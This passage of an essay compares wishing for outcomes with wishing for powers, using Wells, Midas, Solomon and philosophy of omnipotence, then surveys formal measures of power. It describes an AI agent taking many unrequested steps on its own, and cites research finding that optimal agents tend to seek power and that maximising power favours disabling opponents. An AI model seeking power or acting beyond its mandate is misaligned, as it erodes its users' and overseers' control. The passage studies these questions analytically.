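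A request for a power has fewer gaps than a wish for a rescue, which has to cover everything that could happen in a fire. But a mistake in the power request about who the wisher is or what they want affects everything the holder does afterwards, while a mistake in a rescue wish spoils only one rescue. Some of these lasting mistakes are also hard for the wisher to notice. Midas knew by dinner that something was wrong, but a wisher whose desires had shrunk to fit their abilities would feel satisfied.

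### Who chooses the means

Suppose the granter interprets the request well and gives the holder the general power most people imagine, in which whatever the holder wills happens. H. G. Wells followed such a power to its end in *The Man Who Could Work Miracles*, which appeared in the *Illustrated London News* in the summer of 1898, according to Literariness' *Analysis of H. G. Wells's The Man Who Could Work Miracles* (2022).

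George Fotheringay, a clerk, discovers his gift in a pub while arguing that miracles are impossible. He tells a lamp to turn upside down and go on burning, and it does. At home he wills a match into his hand and finds it is a safety match, which he cannot light. Later he makes a walking stick burst into flower and, hearing footsteps, tells it to "go back". He means for it to change back, but it flies backwards and hits a constable on the shin. When the constable annoys him, Fotheringay tells him to go to Hades, and the man vanishes.

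Literariness describes the gift as the power to make a whim real just by imagining it. The accident with the stick suggests that the power doesn't simply follow what Fotheringay has in mind, because if it did, the stick would have turned back into dry wood.

A minister named Maydig then encourages him to try larger miracles. The two men cure drunkards, drain a swamp and improve the local railway. At three in the morning Fotheringay wants to go home, so Maydig suggests stopping the moon, as Joshua did in the Bible, by halting the Earth's rotation. When Fotheringay orders the Earth to stop rotating, everything on its surface keeps moving at more than five hundred miles an hour. This destroys the village and every living creature except Fotheringay, who has just enough time to wish himself down safely.

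The command to "stop rotating" was unambiguous, and the Earth stopped. But Fotheringay had not said whether the sea, the houses and the people should stop too. Something in the power determined that, just as it had determined what kind of match he got.

A command power works like a second wish-granter. The holder names an outcome, and the power determines the method and side effects by whatever standards it has. Someone who uses it fifty times has therefore made fifty requests for specific outcomes, even if they dealt with the original granter only once.

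If each command is as risky as an ordinary outcome request, asking for the power increases the total risk, because the original grant can also misfire. With the same figures as before, the risk over fifty uses rises from 64% to 71%.

The second granter might be faithful. Fotheringay's power often fills gaps sensibly. When he wills himself a goose egg for breakfast, it arrives cooked. After the catastrophe, he orders the power to leave him and everything to return to how it was before the lamp turned over. On its own, the order to restore everything might have brought the power back too, and with his memory gone, he could have started the same argument and destroyed the world again. Instead, the power combines the two orders as he wants. But a wisher lucky enough to get a faithful command power had a first granter capable of making one, and could probably have asked that granter for outcomes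 directly.

A good objection to calling such a power a granter is that someone who raises an arm also wills a result and leaves the details to nerves and muscles they know little about. Fotheringay expects his gift to be no harder to master than a bicycle.

The comparison with an arm holds for small commands. An arm does a limited number of things, in much the same way each time, and its owner learned to use it over years when most mistakes did no more harm than a spilled drink. A person could learn a command power in the same way if it were equally regular. But a command power also lets its holder order things they don't understand, and practising on candles could not prepare Fotheringay for stopping a planet. A power resembles a granter to the extent that carrying out a command involves choices its holder cannot foresee.

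The holder could avoid the problem by controlling every step. If the user in the wheelchair has to move each beam and door separately by will, the building will not explode unless they choose to blow it up. But a rescue that took a thousand one-second adjustments would last almost seventeen minutes while the fire kept burning. The user would also need to know which beams were holding up the ceiling. Controlling every step prevents misreadings but removes most of the speed and ease that made the power attractive.

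People who use AI agents already face this choice. Schneier and Raghavan describe how the AI researcher Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to find the cause of a stray scroll bar in a web app. While he was away, it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the bug, started a local web server to collect measurements, and found the bug. Willison had not asked for any of those steps, but approving each one would have taken much of the time the agent saved him.

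The two writers point to a compromise in which the software around the model can restrict the means it uses without choosing them. For example, an agent with no access to a payment system cannot spend its user's money. A command power with similar restrictions would keep some of the speed and prevent some of the disasters, but its holder would have to think of the restrictions in advance.

### Three kinds of power at the burning building

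How much a power leaves to an unseen interpreter depends on the kind of power. The user in the wheelchair could ask for command over outcomes, like Fotheringay's; for knowledge or skill, which changes what they can work out or do for themselves; or for resources and tools, such as money or a machine that can climb stairs through smoke.

| | Command over outcomes | Knowledge or skill | Resources or tools |
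|---|---|---|---|
| What must the wisher specify? | What counts as a command and, at each use, every result they would reject | Which facts or skills they want, and that their goals should stay the same | What the tool does, how strong it is and how it stops |
| Who picks the route? | The power | The holder | The holder, or people they hire |
| Is the granter still needed? | In effect, at every use | No, once the holder has the knowledge | No, unless the tool needs repair or fuel |
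| Can the holder give it back? | Only if the power can cancel itself | Rarely, but they can decline to use it | Usually, by putting it down |

A user with a command power might say, "Let my mother be safe and sound, whatever else happens." Fotheringay used almost those words about himself as he flew through the air. The power set him down unharmed, but everyone else died. The user's command could likewise save the mother without protecting the neighbours or the firefighters.

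Giving up a command power also depends on luck. Fotheringay could will his gift away because the gift could act on itself and he was still conscious. If the landing had knocked him out, nobody else could have reversed the damage.

The best-known request for knowledge comes from the Bible. In *1 Kings*, as published by the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, God appears to the young King Solomon in a dream and offers him whatever he asks. Solomon says he does not know how to act as king, and asks for "a listening heart" so that he can judge his people and tell good from evil. God is pleased that he did not ask for long life, riches or the death of his enemies, and grants the request, adding riches and glory.

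Solomon soon has to use the gift. A baby has died in the night, and two women who share a house each claim to be the mother of another baby, who is still alive. Solomon sends for a sword and orders his servants to cut the living child in two. One woman begs him to give the baby to her rival instead of killing it, while the other tells him to go ahead. Solomon gives the child to the woman who wanted it to live.

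Solomon devised that test himself, without further help from God. He ordered a child's death without wanting it, and the plan worked because the women had time to speak before his servants could carry out the order. If he had been given a power that carried out his commands at once, the order would have killed the baby.

Solomon's story is weak evidence that asking for wisdom is safe in general, because his granter was exceptionally generous. A God who adds riches without being asked would probably have handled a request for riches kindly too. With an unknown granter, wisdom is one of the riskiest things to request. Solomon asked to be able to distinguish good from evil, which leaves the granter to decide what good and evil are. A hostile granter could replace his standards with its own, and he would then judge the change by the new standards.

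Factual knowledge and practical skill do not carry the same danger, because they can leave the holder's goals unchanged. Suppose the user outside the fire learns which staircase will hold for another ten minutes. They can tell the firefighters, who can inspect it before stepping on it. But the user still cannot climb the stairs, and if nobody else is there, the knowledge may be useless. A holder also cannot easily give back what they have learned, although they can choose not to act on it.

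Tools make up for that weakness. A machine that could carry the user upstairs would let them search for their mother and stop or turn back at any time. The user would have to specify how much heat the machine can stand, how it steers and what happens when its operator lets go of the controls. An engineer could write those requirements without knowing anything about the user's feelings for their mother or the dog.

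Some things that look like tools are really command powers. The apprentice's broom was a household object, but he gave it a task and it chose how to carry on. Money is a mixed case. The user could offer a strong runner a large reward to get the mother out, and the runner would have to interpret that request but, being human, would not consider blowing up the building.

### Small steps that the holder can undo

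The best defence of asking for a power is that a power over small, visible and reversible steps leaves the granter less to interpret than an outcome does. To grant a rescue safely, the granter would have to rank every way the rescue could go, whereas to build a lifting machine it needs only a load, a speed and a way to stop. These requirements are the same whether the holder later uses the machine to rescue their mother or to move a piano.

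Limiting the tool's strength also rules out the worst ways of reaching a goal. Yudkowsky points out that a stronger genie could increase the mother's distance from the building by detonating a nuclear weapon or flinging her out of the Solar System. A machine that can lift fifty kilograms can do neither, though it could still drop a beam on someone.

Midas shows that the three conditions are not quite enough. His steps were small, since each touch changed a single object, and he could see every result immediately. But he could not turn the bread back or choose not to change it. A safe power must therefore also act only when its holder chooses. This would have saved him even if the gold were permanent, because he could have stopped after the apple.

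A delay between command and effect can also help. After destroying the world, Fotheringay orders that nothing he says should happen until he adds the word "Off!" This lets him word his final request carefully, and he wishes he had thought of it earlier. The delay would have prevented the accident with the stick by giving him time to notice that "go back" was ambiguous. It might not have saved the Earth, because he would have found nothing wrong with the words of his order for the planet to stop, and would have said "Off!" To see what the order would do, he would have needed a preview from whatever was filling in the details, and he would have had to trust it.

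Whether limits can make a command power safe depends on how the wisher states them. A rule that no command may do serious harm requires something to judge what serious harm is, so it needs the same unseen interpreter. A rule that commands can move only objects the holder can see, within ten metres and up to fifty kilograms, needs no such judgement, but it reduces the power to a tool for moving things without hands.

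The defence therefore works for most tools, and for factual knowledge and skills that the holder can test before relying on them. It does not work for wisdom, because the holder may be unable to see or undo a change in their own standards. It also does not work for an unrestricted command power, which is what people usually mean when they wish for omnipotence.

Even a request for a simple tool leaves the granter to determine how it arrives. Mr White used the monkey's paw to wish for a resource, two hundred pounds, which was a small sum he could have counted, spent slowly or given away. The money itself was harmless, but the way the paw delivered it was not. A wisher who asks for a machine could likewise receive it through a fatal accident at the factory. The risk should be lower for ordinary objects, because they often turn up in harmless ways. If the Outcome Pump had to produce a ladder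 outside a burning building, a fire engine would most likely bring it.

The safer powers are also much less general than the one the wisher wanted. A lifting machine cannot cure an illness, and someone with a thousand tools still needs the skill and time to combine them. Sooner or later the holder will want something their tools cannot do. They must then give up the goal, reach it by ordinary means, or go back to the granter, which is what asking for a power was meant to avoid.

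## What no power can do

Someone who has seen how soon a lifting machine reaches its limits may ask instead for the ability to achieve every goal. Philosophers and theologians have argued for centuries about whether such a power is coherent. If it isn't, no granter can supply it, and the wisher leaves the granter to decide what to supply instead.

### The stone

The best-known objection is the paradox of the stone. Could an all-powerful being create a stone too heavy for it to lift? If not, there is something it cannot do. If so, there is still something it cannot do, which is lift the stone.

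According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence*, the second half of this argument is invalid as it stands. A being that could create the stone may still be able to do everything, because there is no stone it cannot lift unless it creates one. The paradox is therefore a problem only for a being that is all-powerful at every moment and could not have been otherwise, as traditional theology says of God.

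A holder, by contrast, was an ordinary person until the granter gave them the power, and they may lose it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* describes an omnipotent agent named Jane who can make a stone, lift it, and later give up her omnipotence so that she can no longer move it. Fotheringay similarly ordered his gift to leave him. A safe power needs a way for its holder to give it up, so the paradox does not apply to the kind of power a careful wisher would want.

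Thomas Aquinas considers three meanings of "able to do anything" in *God's Power*, part of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*. The first is the ability to do everything that created things can do, which he rejects as too narrow because God's power must extend further. The second is the ability to do whatever is possible for one's own power, which he rejects as circular because it only means being able to do what one is able to do. He settles on the third, the ability to do everything that does not imply a contradiction. God's inability to make a man who is a donkey is therefore not a weakness, because the words do not describe anything that could exist.

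Aquinas's rule also excludes changing the past. Raising the dead involves no contradiction, so God can do it. But if Socrates sat down yesterday, making it true that he didn't would require him both to have sat and not to have sat. A granter could have given Mrs White her son back in perfect health, but could not have made it true that he had never died. Fotheringay's last order could rebuild the world and wipe his memory, but the world would still have been destroyed once. For most practical goals, a complete repair would be as good as changing the past.

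In 1963, George Mavrodes applied the same rule to the stone. He argued that a stone an omnipotent being cannot lift is a contradiction, so being unable to make one is no limitation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "making a stone that its maker cannot lift" describes a possible action, since any builder can do it by pouring enough concrete. If omnipotence means being able to perform every action that somebody could perform, a being that can never lose its strength is not omnipotent, because it cannot make a stone too heavy for itself to lift.

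Harry Frankfurt's reply, published in 1964, begins from Descartes's view that God can make contradictions true. Such a being could make a stone too heavy for it to lift and then lift it. Hardly any philosophers accept Descartes's view. If God could make two times four equal nine, then it would be possible for two times four to equal nine, which it isn't. A wisher should not want such a granter anyway, since it could rescue their mother and leave her in the fire at the same time.

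A more modest definition calls a being omnipotent if it can do everything that it is logically possible for that being to do. Alvin Plantinga and others tested this with McEar, an imaginary creature who by nature can do nothing but scratch his ear. If he can scratch it, he counts as omnipotent. A literal granter could apply the same reasoning to a wish for every power that a being like the wisher could have. If it interpreted "like the wisher" narrowly enough, the wisher would already have all those powers, and the granter would not have to do anything.

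Erik Wielenberg defines an omnipotent being as one that never fails to do something even partly because it lacks power. This excludes McEar, who does fail for that reason, but it doesn't require an omnipotent being to draw a round square, since nobody fails at that for lack of power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Wielenberg leaves "lack of power" unexplained. A faithful granter would understand the phrase well enough, but a literal one would need the definition that the wisher was looking for.

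Other people's choices may set another limit. Plantinga holds that only Caesar could have brought it about that Caesar freely chose not to cross the Rubicon, because a choice that someone else had arranged would not have been free. In Langford's *The Parable of Aladdina*, a girl asks a jinn to make everyone be nice to each other. The jinn says this is impossible, because people have to choose to be good, and anyone he made good would be a new being in the old body. Philosophers who think a choice can be both caused and free would disagree with the jinn. But if Plantinga is right, someone who wants a friend to forgive them freely can only apologise and wait, whatever power they have.

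### Wishes about wishes

Douglas Hofstadter imagines what could happen without the usual rule against wishing for more wishes. In his dialogue *Little Harmonic Labyrinth*, from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Achilles frees a genie and wishes for a hundred wishes instead of three. The genie may grant ordinary wishes, such as ten bottles of beer, but not "meta-wishes", or wishes about wishes. He feels sorry for Achilles, so he rubs his own lamp and asks a higher genie for permission. She has to ask a genie above her, and so on without end. Each genie works twice as fast as the one below, so the infinite chain of requests takes only a moment. Achilles receives one "Typeless Wish", which can be about anything, including itself.

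Achilles then says, "I wish my wish would not be granted." If the genie grants this wish, it has not been granted, and if the genie refuses, Achilles gets what he asked for. Hofstadter's narrator declines to describe what happens next. Achilles later learns that "the System crashed", and he has lost both the genie and his remaining wishes.

A similar problem arises if the holder's goal is to be unable to achieve their goals. If this goal concerns only the future, there is no contradiction, because the holder achieves one last goal and is powerless from then on. But if the goal is never to achieve any goal, including this one, nobody can achieve it, however powerful they are, because doing so would mean they had achieved a goal.

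Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, discusses someone whose only desire is that none of their desires be satisfied. This desire is satisfied if and only if it is not. One reply is that nobody can have such a desire. Roughly, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that one thinks will bring it about. Here there is no consistent way to sort possible worlds into those the person wants and those they don't. Someone might sincerely believe that a hypnotist had given them this desire, and be wrong. If this reply is right, an unlimited power would not have to satisfy the desire, since there would be no goal to achieve.

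That reply does not cover every case, because some states of affairs are coherent but impossible for a particular person to bring about. Schwarz, in *Desiring to undo one's existence*, suggests that someone may coherently want the world to contain no conscious subjects at any time, but cannot coherently want to be the one who makes it so. A holder who regrets ever receiving a power from a genie can run into the same limit. Someone without the power can make sure they never receive it by leaving the lamp alone, but the holder no longer can, even if they can do almost everything else.

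To avoid these problems, the power needs to exclude only goals that the holder could not bring about without contradiction, which is Aquinas's rule applied to one person. The holder loses nothing by this, because no power could have achieved those goals. Keeping the genie's ban on all wishes about wishes would also prevent the crash, but it would rule out a great deal that is harmless, including the hundred wishes Achilles first wanted. It would even ban the request for the power, which is a wish about whatever the wisher will want later. Similarly, a power that excluded every goal about the holder's own desires would be no use to a smoker who wanted to stop craving cigarettes.

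An incoherent request is more dangerous if the granter replaces it with something it can grant. In Prodromou's story in Strange Horizons, the genie blames Hofstadter for inspiring wishers who might erase causality. He worries less about people who ask for infinite wishes, because he can twist their words and give them eternal longing, so that they have infinitely many wishes in the sense of things they want. A wisher who asks for an impossible power risks the same kind of substitution.

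### Each goal and all goals together

"I can achieve all my goals" can mean that the holder can achieve each goal separately, or that they can achieve all of them together. Suppose a holder who has just received a serious diagnosis wants their sister to know, but also wants to spare her the pain of knowing. They can achieve either goal, by telling her or by keeping it secret, but no power could achieve both.

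The earlier condition *G* ⊆ *A*, that each thing the wisher wants is something they can bring about, expresses only the first meaning. The second also requires *A* to contain the state of affairs in which everything in *G* is true at once. If two of the goals contradict each other, there is no such state.

The stone paradox combines two tasks that are each possible alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can create a stone they cannot lift, and someone can lift a stone they have just created, but nobody can create a stone they cannot lift and then immediately lift it.

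Some people have goals that conflict in this way even though each is reasonable. Bertram (2008), in *Wanting not to get what you want*, says that he wants some of his desires to go unsatisfied over his life. He supposes that he is rational and fully informed, so he does not mean foolish desires, such as wanting to drink a clear liquid that is really acid. If all his other desires were satisfied, his desire to miss out on something would not be, though he can easily satisfy it by giving up one of the others. A granter could not satisfy all of his desires, but it could give him the ability to satisfy each one and let him choose which to give up.

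The distinction is a reason to ask for an ability rather than an automatic effect. If Ian, whose every wish came true immediately, had wanted two incompatible things at the same time, his power could have granted only one of them, or neither. The holder with the diagnosis, by contrast, can think for a week before deciding whether to tell their sister.

Some things are likewise possible for any one person but not for everyone at once. Aladdina's third wish in Langford's story is for everyone in the world to have a pot of gold and so be rich. The jinn gives each person two hundred gold pieces, and within three days the gold is worth so little that poor families melt it into cooking pots. A pot of gold would have made any one person rich, but giving one to everybody leaves food and clean water as scarce as before. Only Aladdina's family gains, because the jinn has filled her pot with rare antique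 coins that nobody else has.

### Two holders

Conflicts between people limit power more than conflicts within one person do, because no single person can choose between the goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two supposedly omnipotent agents, Dick and Jane. Dick tries to move a feather while Jane tries to keep it still. If neither prevails, Dick cannot move a feather and Jane cannot keep one still, and it would be absurd to call either omnipotent.

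Even if both still have the ability, they lack the opportunity, and the encyclopedia defines power as ability together with opportunity. A wisher needs the two together as well. The user in the wheelchair would not care that they were able in principle to lift their mother out of the fire if somebody else was always going to prevent it.

Mele and Smith (1988), in *The New Paradox of the Stone*, argue that two omnipotent beings could coexist. They imagine that Fred, who is omnipotent, creates an omnipotent companion called Barney and then tries to lift a stone that Barney is trying to hold down. It is impossible to move a stone that an omnipotent being wants kept still, or to hold down one that an omnipotent being wants moved, so neither Fred nor Barney has failed to do anything possible. The stone can still move or stay where it is, provided that nothing causes it to do so.

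That solution lets both of them be called omnipotent, but it would not satisfy a wisher. Mele and Smith concede that two such beings who opposed each other in everything they did would accomplish less than an ordinary human being. Under any definition of omnipotence, two people with opposed goals cannot both have a power that guarantees success.

David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, proved a similar result mathematically in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). He defines a device as having a setup that can vary and a yes-or-no output, called its conclusion. One device controls another if, for either answer, yes or no, some setup of the first guarantees that the second gives that answer and that the first correctly reports it. Two devices are "distinguishable" if no setup of one rules out any setup of the other, which Wolpert loosely compares to each having free will.

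No two distinguishable devices can control each other. If they could, one setup of the first device would force both outputs to be "yes", and one setup of the second would force both to be "no". Because the setups are independent, both could occur together, and each output would then have to be "yes" and "no" at once. Wolpert jokingly calls this result, together with a related one about devices that can emulate each other, a "monotheism theorem".

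The theorem allows one device to control another, and many devices to control things other than each other. But at most one of any two independent holders can have guaranteed control over the other. Both can have great power over lamps, beams and staircases, as long as they do not want opposite things done to the same object.

Skow describes an even simpler conflict that requires no special power. A wants only that B be well off, and B wants only that A be badly off. Suppose, as some philosophers believe, that being well off means getting what one wants. If A gets what A wants, then A and B are both well off. But B is well off only if B's desire is satisfied, which requires A to be badly off. If A doesn't get what A wants, A is badly off, as B wanted. That makes B well off, so A's desire is satisfied after all. A faithful granter serving both would face a contradiction even if it left things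 as they are. Skow avoids the contradiction by allowing desires to be partly satisfied, which suggests that two such people could at best each get part of what they want.

### Limits from physics and computation

Logic allows many things that physics does not. A message from Earth takes at least three minutes to reach Mars because nothing travels faster than light. A holder on Earth who is bound by known physics therefore could not warn someone on Mars of a danger one minute away. The Outcome Pump would have to obey the same laws, and so would any power it produced. A magical granter might be able to suspend them, so a wisher who asks for everything "possible" has to say whether that means logically or physically possible.

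Computation also has limits. Some tasks are possible in principle but would take too long. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 10^32 times the age of the universe to check them all. There are other tasks that no computer can complete, however fast it is. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever.

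Turing's result is another case in which each question can be answered but no single method answers them all. Any given program either stops or doesn't, and a trivial program can print the right answer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) makes the general point that any single output value can be computed by a machine that prints that value and halts. But a person who does not know the answer does not know which machine to choose. They can answer only in the sense that a burglar can open a combination lock by dialing the right numbers without knowing what they are.

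Wolpert's limits on prediction apply whatever the laws of physics are, and even to machines more powerful than any ordinary computer. Suppose someone asks a machine whether its answer to this very question will be "no". Either answer, "yes" or "no", would be wrong. For every device, there is some yes-or-no question about the world that no setup can guarantee it will answer correctly, even if its program contains the right answer. This limit arises because the device is part of the world it predicts.

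A holder is also part of the world they are trying to change, so they cannot foresee everything perfectly, including their own conclusions. This matters because the argument for requesting a power depends on the holder noticing and correcting mistakes. But the loss is limited, because Wolpert also proves that for any particular question some device can answer it reliably, and he points out that people often care about only certain questions. For example, whether a staircase will bear someone's weight for ten minutes does not usually depend on what the person asking will conclude.

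### "As much power as possible"

The natural fix is to ask for as much power as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly defines omnipotence as maximal power, meaning that no being could have more power overall. It calls this the only sense of the word with a chance of being intelligible. A maximally powerful being need not be able to do the impossible, or even everything that some weaker being can do. This definition therefore avoids the objections about the stone, the past and the self-defeating wish.

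But the repaired request requires a way to tell which of two powers is greater. That is easy when one includes the other, as when someone who can lift a hundred kilograms can also lift fifty. It is harder to compare the power to cure any disease with the power to control the weather, since neither includes the other. If a granter can provide either power but not both, and can't add to either, each is "as much as possible" in the sense that no available power includes it and adds more. A literal granter could then supply whichever it liked.

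Any two finite powers could be compared by counting their possible results, but the answers would often be absurd. Someone who can arrange twenty pebbles in any order can produce more than two quintillion results, while someone who can cure any one of ten thousand diseases can produce only ten thousand, so arranging pebbles would count as the greater power. To prefer the cures, the granter has to know that the wisher doesn't care about the order of the pebbles, which brings back some of the values that asking for a power was supposed to let the wisher leave out. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proposed better measures, but each depends on some choice about which differences count.

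There may also be no maximum strength. If a magical granter could always make the holder a little stronger, "as strong as possible" would not describe any particular strength, just as there is no largest whole number. Physical limits might set a maximum, but a power close to it would be very strange for a human to have.

A more serious problem is that the repaired request asks for a maximum, like the wish that blew up the burning building. A granter told to maximise the holder's power could sacrifice their health, memory or affection for other people if any of these took up resources that could increase that power. It would also have a reason to disable anyone able to resist. Dick could move the feather whenever he liked if Jane were not there, so the surest way to maximise one person's power is to leave nobody else able to oppose them.

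Asking for enough power rather than the most possible avoids this pressure. If the request is for a machine that can carry at least one adult down a burning staircase, a machine that can carry a thousand meets it no better. The granter can stop once it has met the requirement, and an ordinary machine would be enough. Thomas's defence of the Outcome Pump relied on the same difference between enough and the most, since an ordinary rescue could meet the modest requirement he proposed.

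The incoherence objection therefore rules out asking for the ability to achieve every conceivable goal, but not asking for a large but limited power. A limited power is enough for the argument for asking once, provided it would replace enough separate requests to justify the risk of granting it.

The earlier figures for a careful holder with fifty goals give an idea of how many that is. If a limited power covered 45 of the goals and the wisher went back to the granter for the other five, the total risk would be about 34%, compared with 28% for a power that covered all fifty and 64% for asking for every outcome separately. If the wisher gave up the last five goals, the risk would fall to 27%. On these assumptions, a limited power would be less risky than asking for every outcome separately if it covered at least thirteen of the fifty goals. That minimum would be lower if a limited power were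 safer to grant than a general one.

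## How general power is measured

Counting possible results, which ranked arranging pebbles above curing diseases, is one way to compare powers. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several others, which differ mainly in how much information they require about what people want.

### Counting options

Counting looks crude, but it follows from three assumptions that each seem reasonable. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, wanted to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. Let *A* ≽ *B* mean that set *A* offers at least as much freedom as set *B*, with ≻ for more freedom and ~ for the same amount. In the notation of Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, the assumptions are:

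1. {*x*} ~ {*y*}. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
2. {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*}. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *A* ∪ {*z*} ≽ *B* ∪ {*z*}, for any option *z* that is in neither set. Adding the same new option to both sets does not change their ranking.

If the ranking is also transitive, so that *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C* imply *A* ≽ *C*, only one rule satisfies all three:

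*A* ≽ *B* exactly when #*A* ≥ #*B*

Here # stands for the number of options. A choice of tea or coffee and a choice of milk or juice show why the rule holds. Tea alone offers the same freedom as milk alone, so adding coffee to both gives {tea, coffee} ~ {milk, coffee}. Coffee alone offers the same freedom as juice alone, so adding milk to both gives {milk, coffee} ~ {milk, juice}. The two original choices therefore offer equal freedom. Similar steps work for larger sets, and the second assumption ranks the larger of two sets higher.

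Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the rule "naive". The economist Amartya Sen objected that the first assumption implies that someone who may only hop home on one leg is as free as someone who may only walk. The rule also gives a second colour of car the same value as a train, so a literal granter could satisfy a request for more options by supplying a million shades of paint.

Ryan describes a repair that Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000. It sorts options into groups whose members are all similar to one another, makes the groups as large as possible, and counts groups instead of options. A blue car, a red car and a train then count as two. But someone has to decide which options are similar, and the answer depends on what people want. If the police are looking for a bank robber's blue car, the robber may care more about a red car than about a train.

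Another repair brings in preferences openly. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, count only "essential" options, meaning those whose removal would reduce the freedom that a set offers. One way to identify them is to list several possible orders of preference and call an option essential if at least one order puts it first. These could be the wisher's own changing preferences, those of everyone in a society, or all those that a reasonable person might have. To compare two sets, Puppe and Xu combine them, find the essential options in the combined set, *E*(*A* ∪ *B*), and see which set contains more of these:

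*A* ≽ *B* exactly when #(*E*(*A* ∪ *B*) ∩ *A*) ≥ #(*E*(*A* ∪ *B*) ∩ *B*)

If every option is always essential, this measure is the same as counting the options. It compares the best option in each set if there is only one order of preference, without ties.

The rule can also produce a circular ranking. In an example adapted from Puppe and Xu, a granter offers three partial treatments for an illness, fluency in two languages, or a complete cure. Each treatment is best for a different symptom and each language appeals to someone, so the treatments beat the languages by three to two, and the languages beat the cure by two to one. But nobody who could have the cure would choose a partial treatment, so the cure beats the treatments by one to zero. A granter told to supply the greatest of the three powers could not do so, because each ranks below one of the others.

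### Empowerment

These rules also ignore chance. A button that works one time in ten counts as an option just like a button that always works. In *Empowerment* (2005), the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that takes reliability into account and does not mention preferences at all:

empowerment = max I(actions; resulting state)

The term I is the mutual information between the actions and the result. It is the number of bits that someone who saw only the result would learn, on average, about which action the agent had taken. One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In symbols:

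I(actions; result) = H(result) − H(result | action)

H is uncertainty in bits. The formula starts with the uncertainty before the action is known and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could divide its choices among the available actions.

An agent with four actions that lead to four distinct results has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the actions lead to the same result, only three results remain, and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. To reach 1.58 bits, the agent must produce each result a third of the time, for example by taking each of the two duplicate actions a sixth of the time. Taking all four actions equally often would give 1.5 bits.

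Empowerment is lower when actions have unreliable results. Suppose one button should light a red lamp and another a green lamp. If the wrong lamp comes on 10% of the time, empowerment is about 0.53 bits. If it comes on half the time, empowerment is zero, because the result no longer depends on the button. If the wrong lamp always comes on, empowerment is a full bit, because whoever presses the buttons still determines the colour.

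The measure also covers longer stretches of action. The original version fixes a sequence of actions in advance and uses only the final state, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig explain in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026). Their version lets the agent react to events along the way and uses the whole history.

A granter could calculate empowerment knowing only what causes what, without knowing the wisher's values. Trivial results therefore count as much as important ones. When each action has a guaranteed result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct results, so it ranks powers in the same order as counting results does. The power to arrange twenty pebbles in any order scores 61 bits, while the power to cure any one of ten thousand diseases scores 13.

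### Averaging over possible goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues take goals into account in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which studies why machines with very different goals might all seek power. Their measure, POWER, is the average of how well an agent could do across a range of goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Each possible goal gives every state of the world a score, *R*. *V*(*s*) is the highest total score the agent could expect to collect from the present state *s* onwards, where each step's score counts *γ* times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts the score of the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. E is an average over goals, weighted by how likely each is, and the factor in front converts the total into a score per step.

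Suppose the holder of a power chooses one of *k* outcomes and then stays with it. Their POWER is the average score of the best outcome available. If each outcome's score is an independent random number between 0 and 1, that average is *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 0.5 for one outcome, 0.67 for two, 0.89 for eight and 0.999 for a thousand. Each extra outcome adds less than the one before because the holder can use only the best one. Empowerment, by contrast, rises by one bit each time the number of outcomes doubles. Arranging pebbles still has a higher POWER than curing diseases on this assumption, but only by about 0.0001.

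The result depends on which goals are averaged. If each outcome is scored independently at random, any arrangement of pebbles is as likely to matter as the cure of a disease. Averaging over the goals of hospital patients would reverse the ranking.

POWER also assumes that the agent pursues every goal perfectly, so a burglar who doesn't know the combination counts as able to open the lock.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

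Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure what a fallible person could achieve. They treat a goal as a set of states, such as all those in which the mother is safely out of the building. For each goal *g*, *V*(*g*) is the probability that the person would reach it if they tried. The person's power in bits is:

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^*ζ*

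The sum Σ runs over all the goals the person might have. Raising each probability to a power *ζ* greater than 1 makes reliable success count for more than a mere chance of it. Heitzig and Potham suggest *ζ* = 2.

Someone who is certain to reach whichever of *k* goals they choose has log₂ *k* bits of power, the same as their empowerment if each goal is a separate outcome. Someone with a half chance of reaching whichever of four goals they choose has log₂ (4 × (½)²) = 0 bits, the same as someone with no choice and one certain outcome. Power can also be negative. If one of four goals will come about at random, whatever the person does, they have log₂ (4 × (¼)²) = −2 bits.

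Estimating these probabilities requires a model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham assume that a person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise tends to choose better actions, though not always the best one. A parameter *β* sets the strength of this tendency, from random choice at zero to perfect choice at infinity. They also assume that people have fixed beliefs about how others will behave, based partly on social norms.

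The formula also assumes that people expect an AI system to do the worst thing it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they include this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for realism. It gives a machine that is trying to raise the measure a reason to tell people in advance how it will respond to them. The formula therefore reflects how its designers want a machine to behave as well as what people can do.

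Because people make mistakes, a longer menu can reduce their power. If each of *k* actions achieves a different goal, the model gives a person this chance of choosing the action they want:

e^*β* / (e^*β* + *k* − 1)

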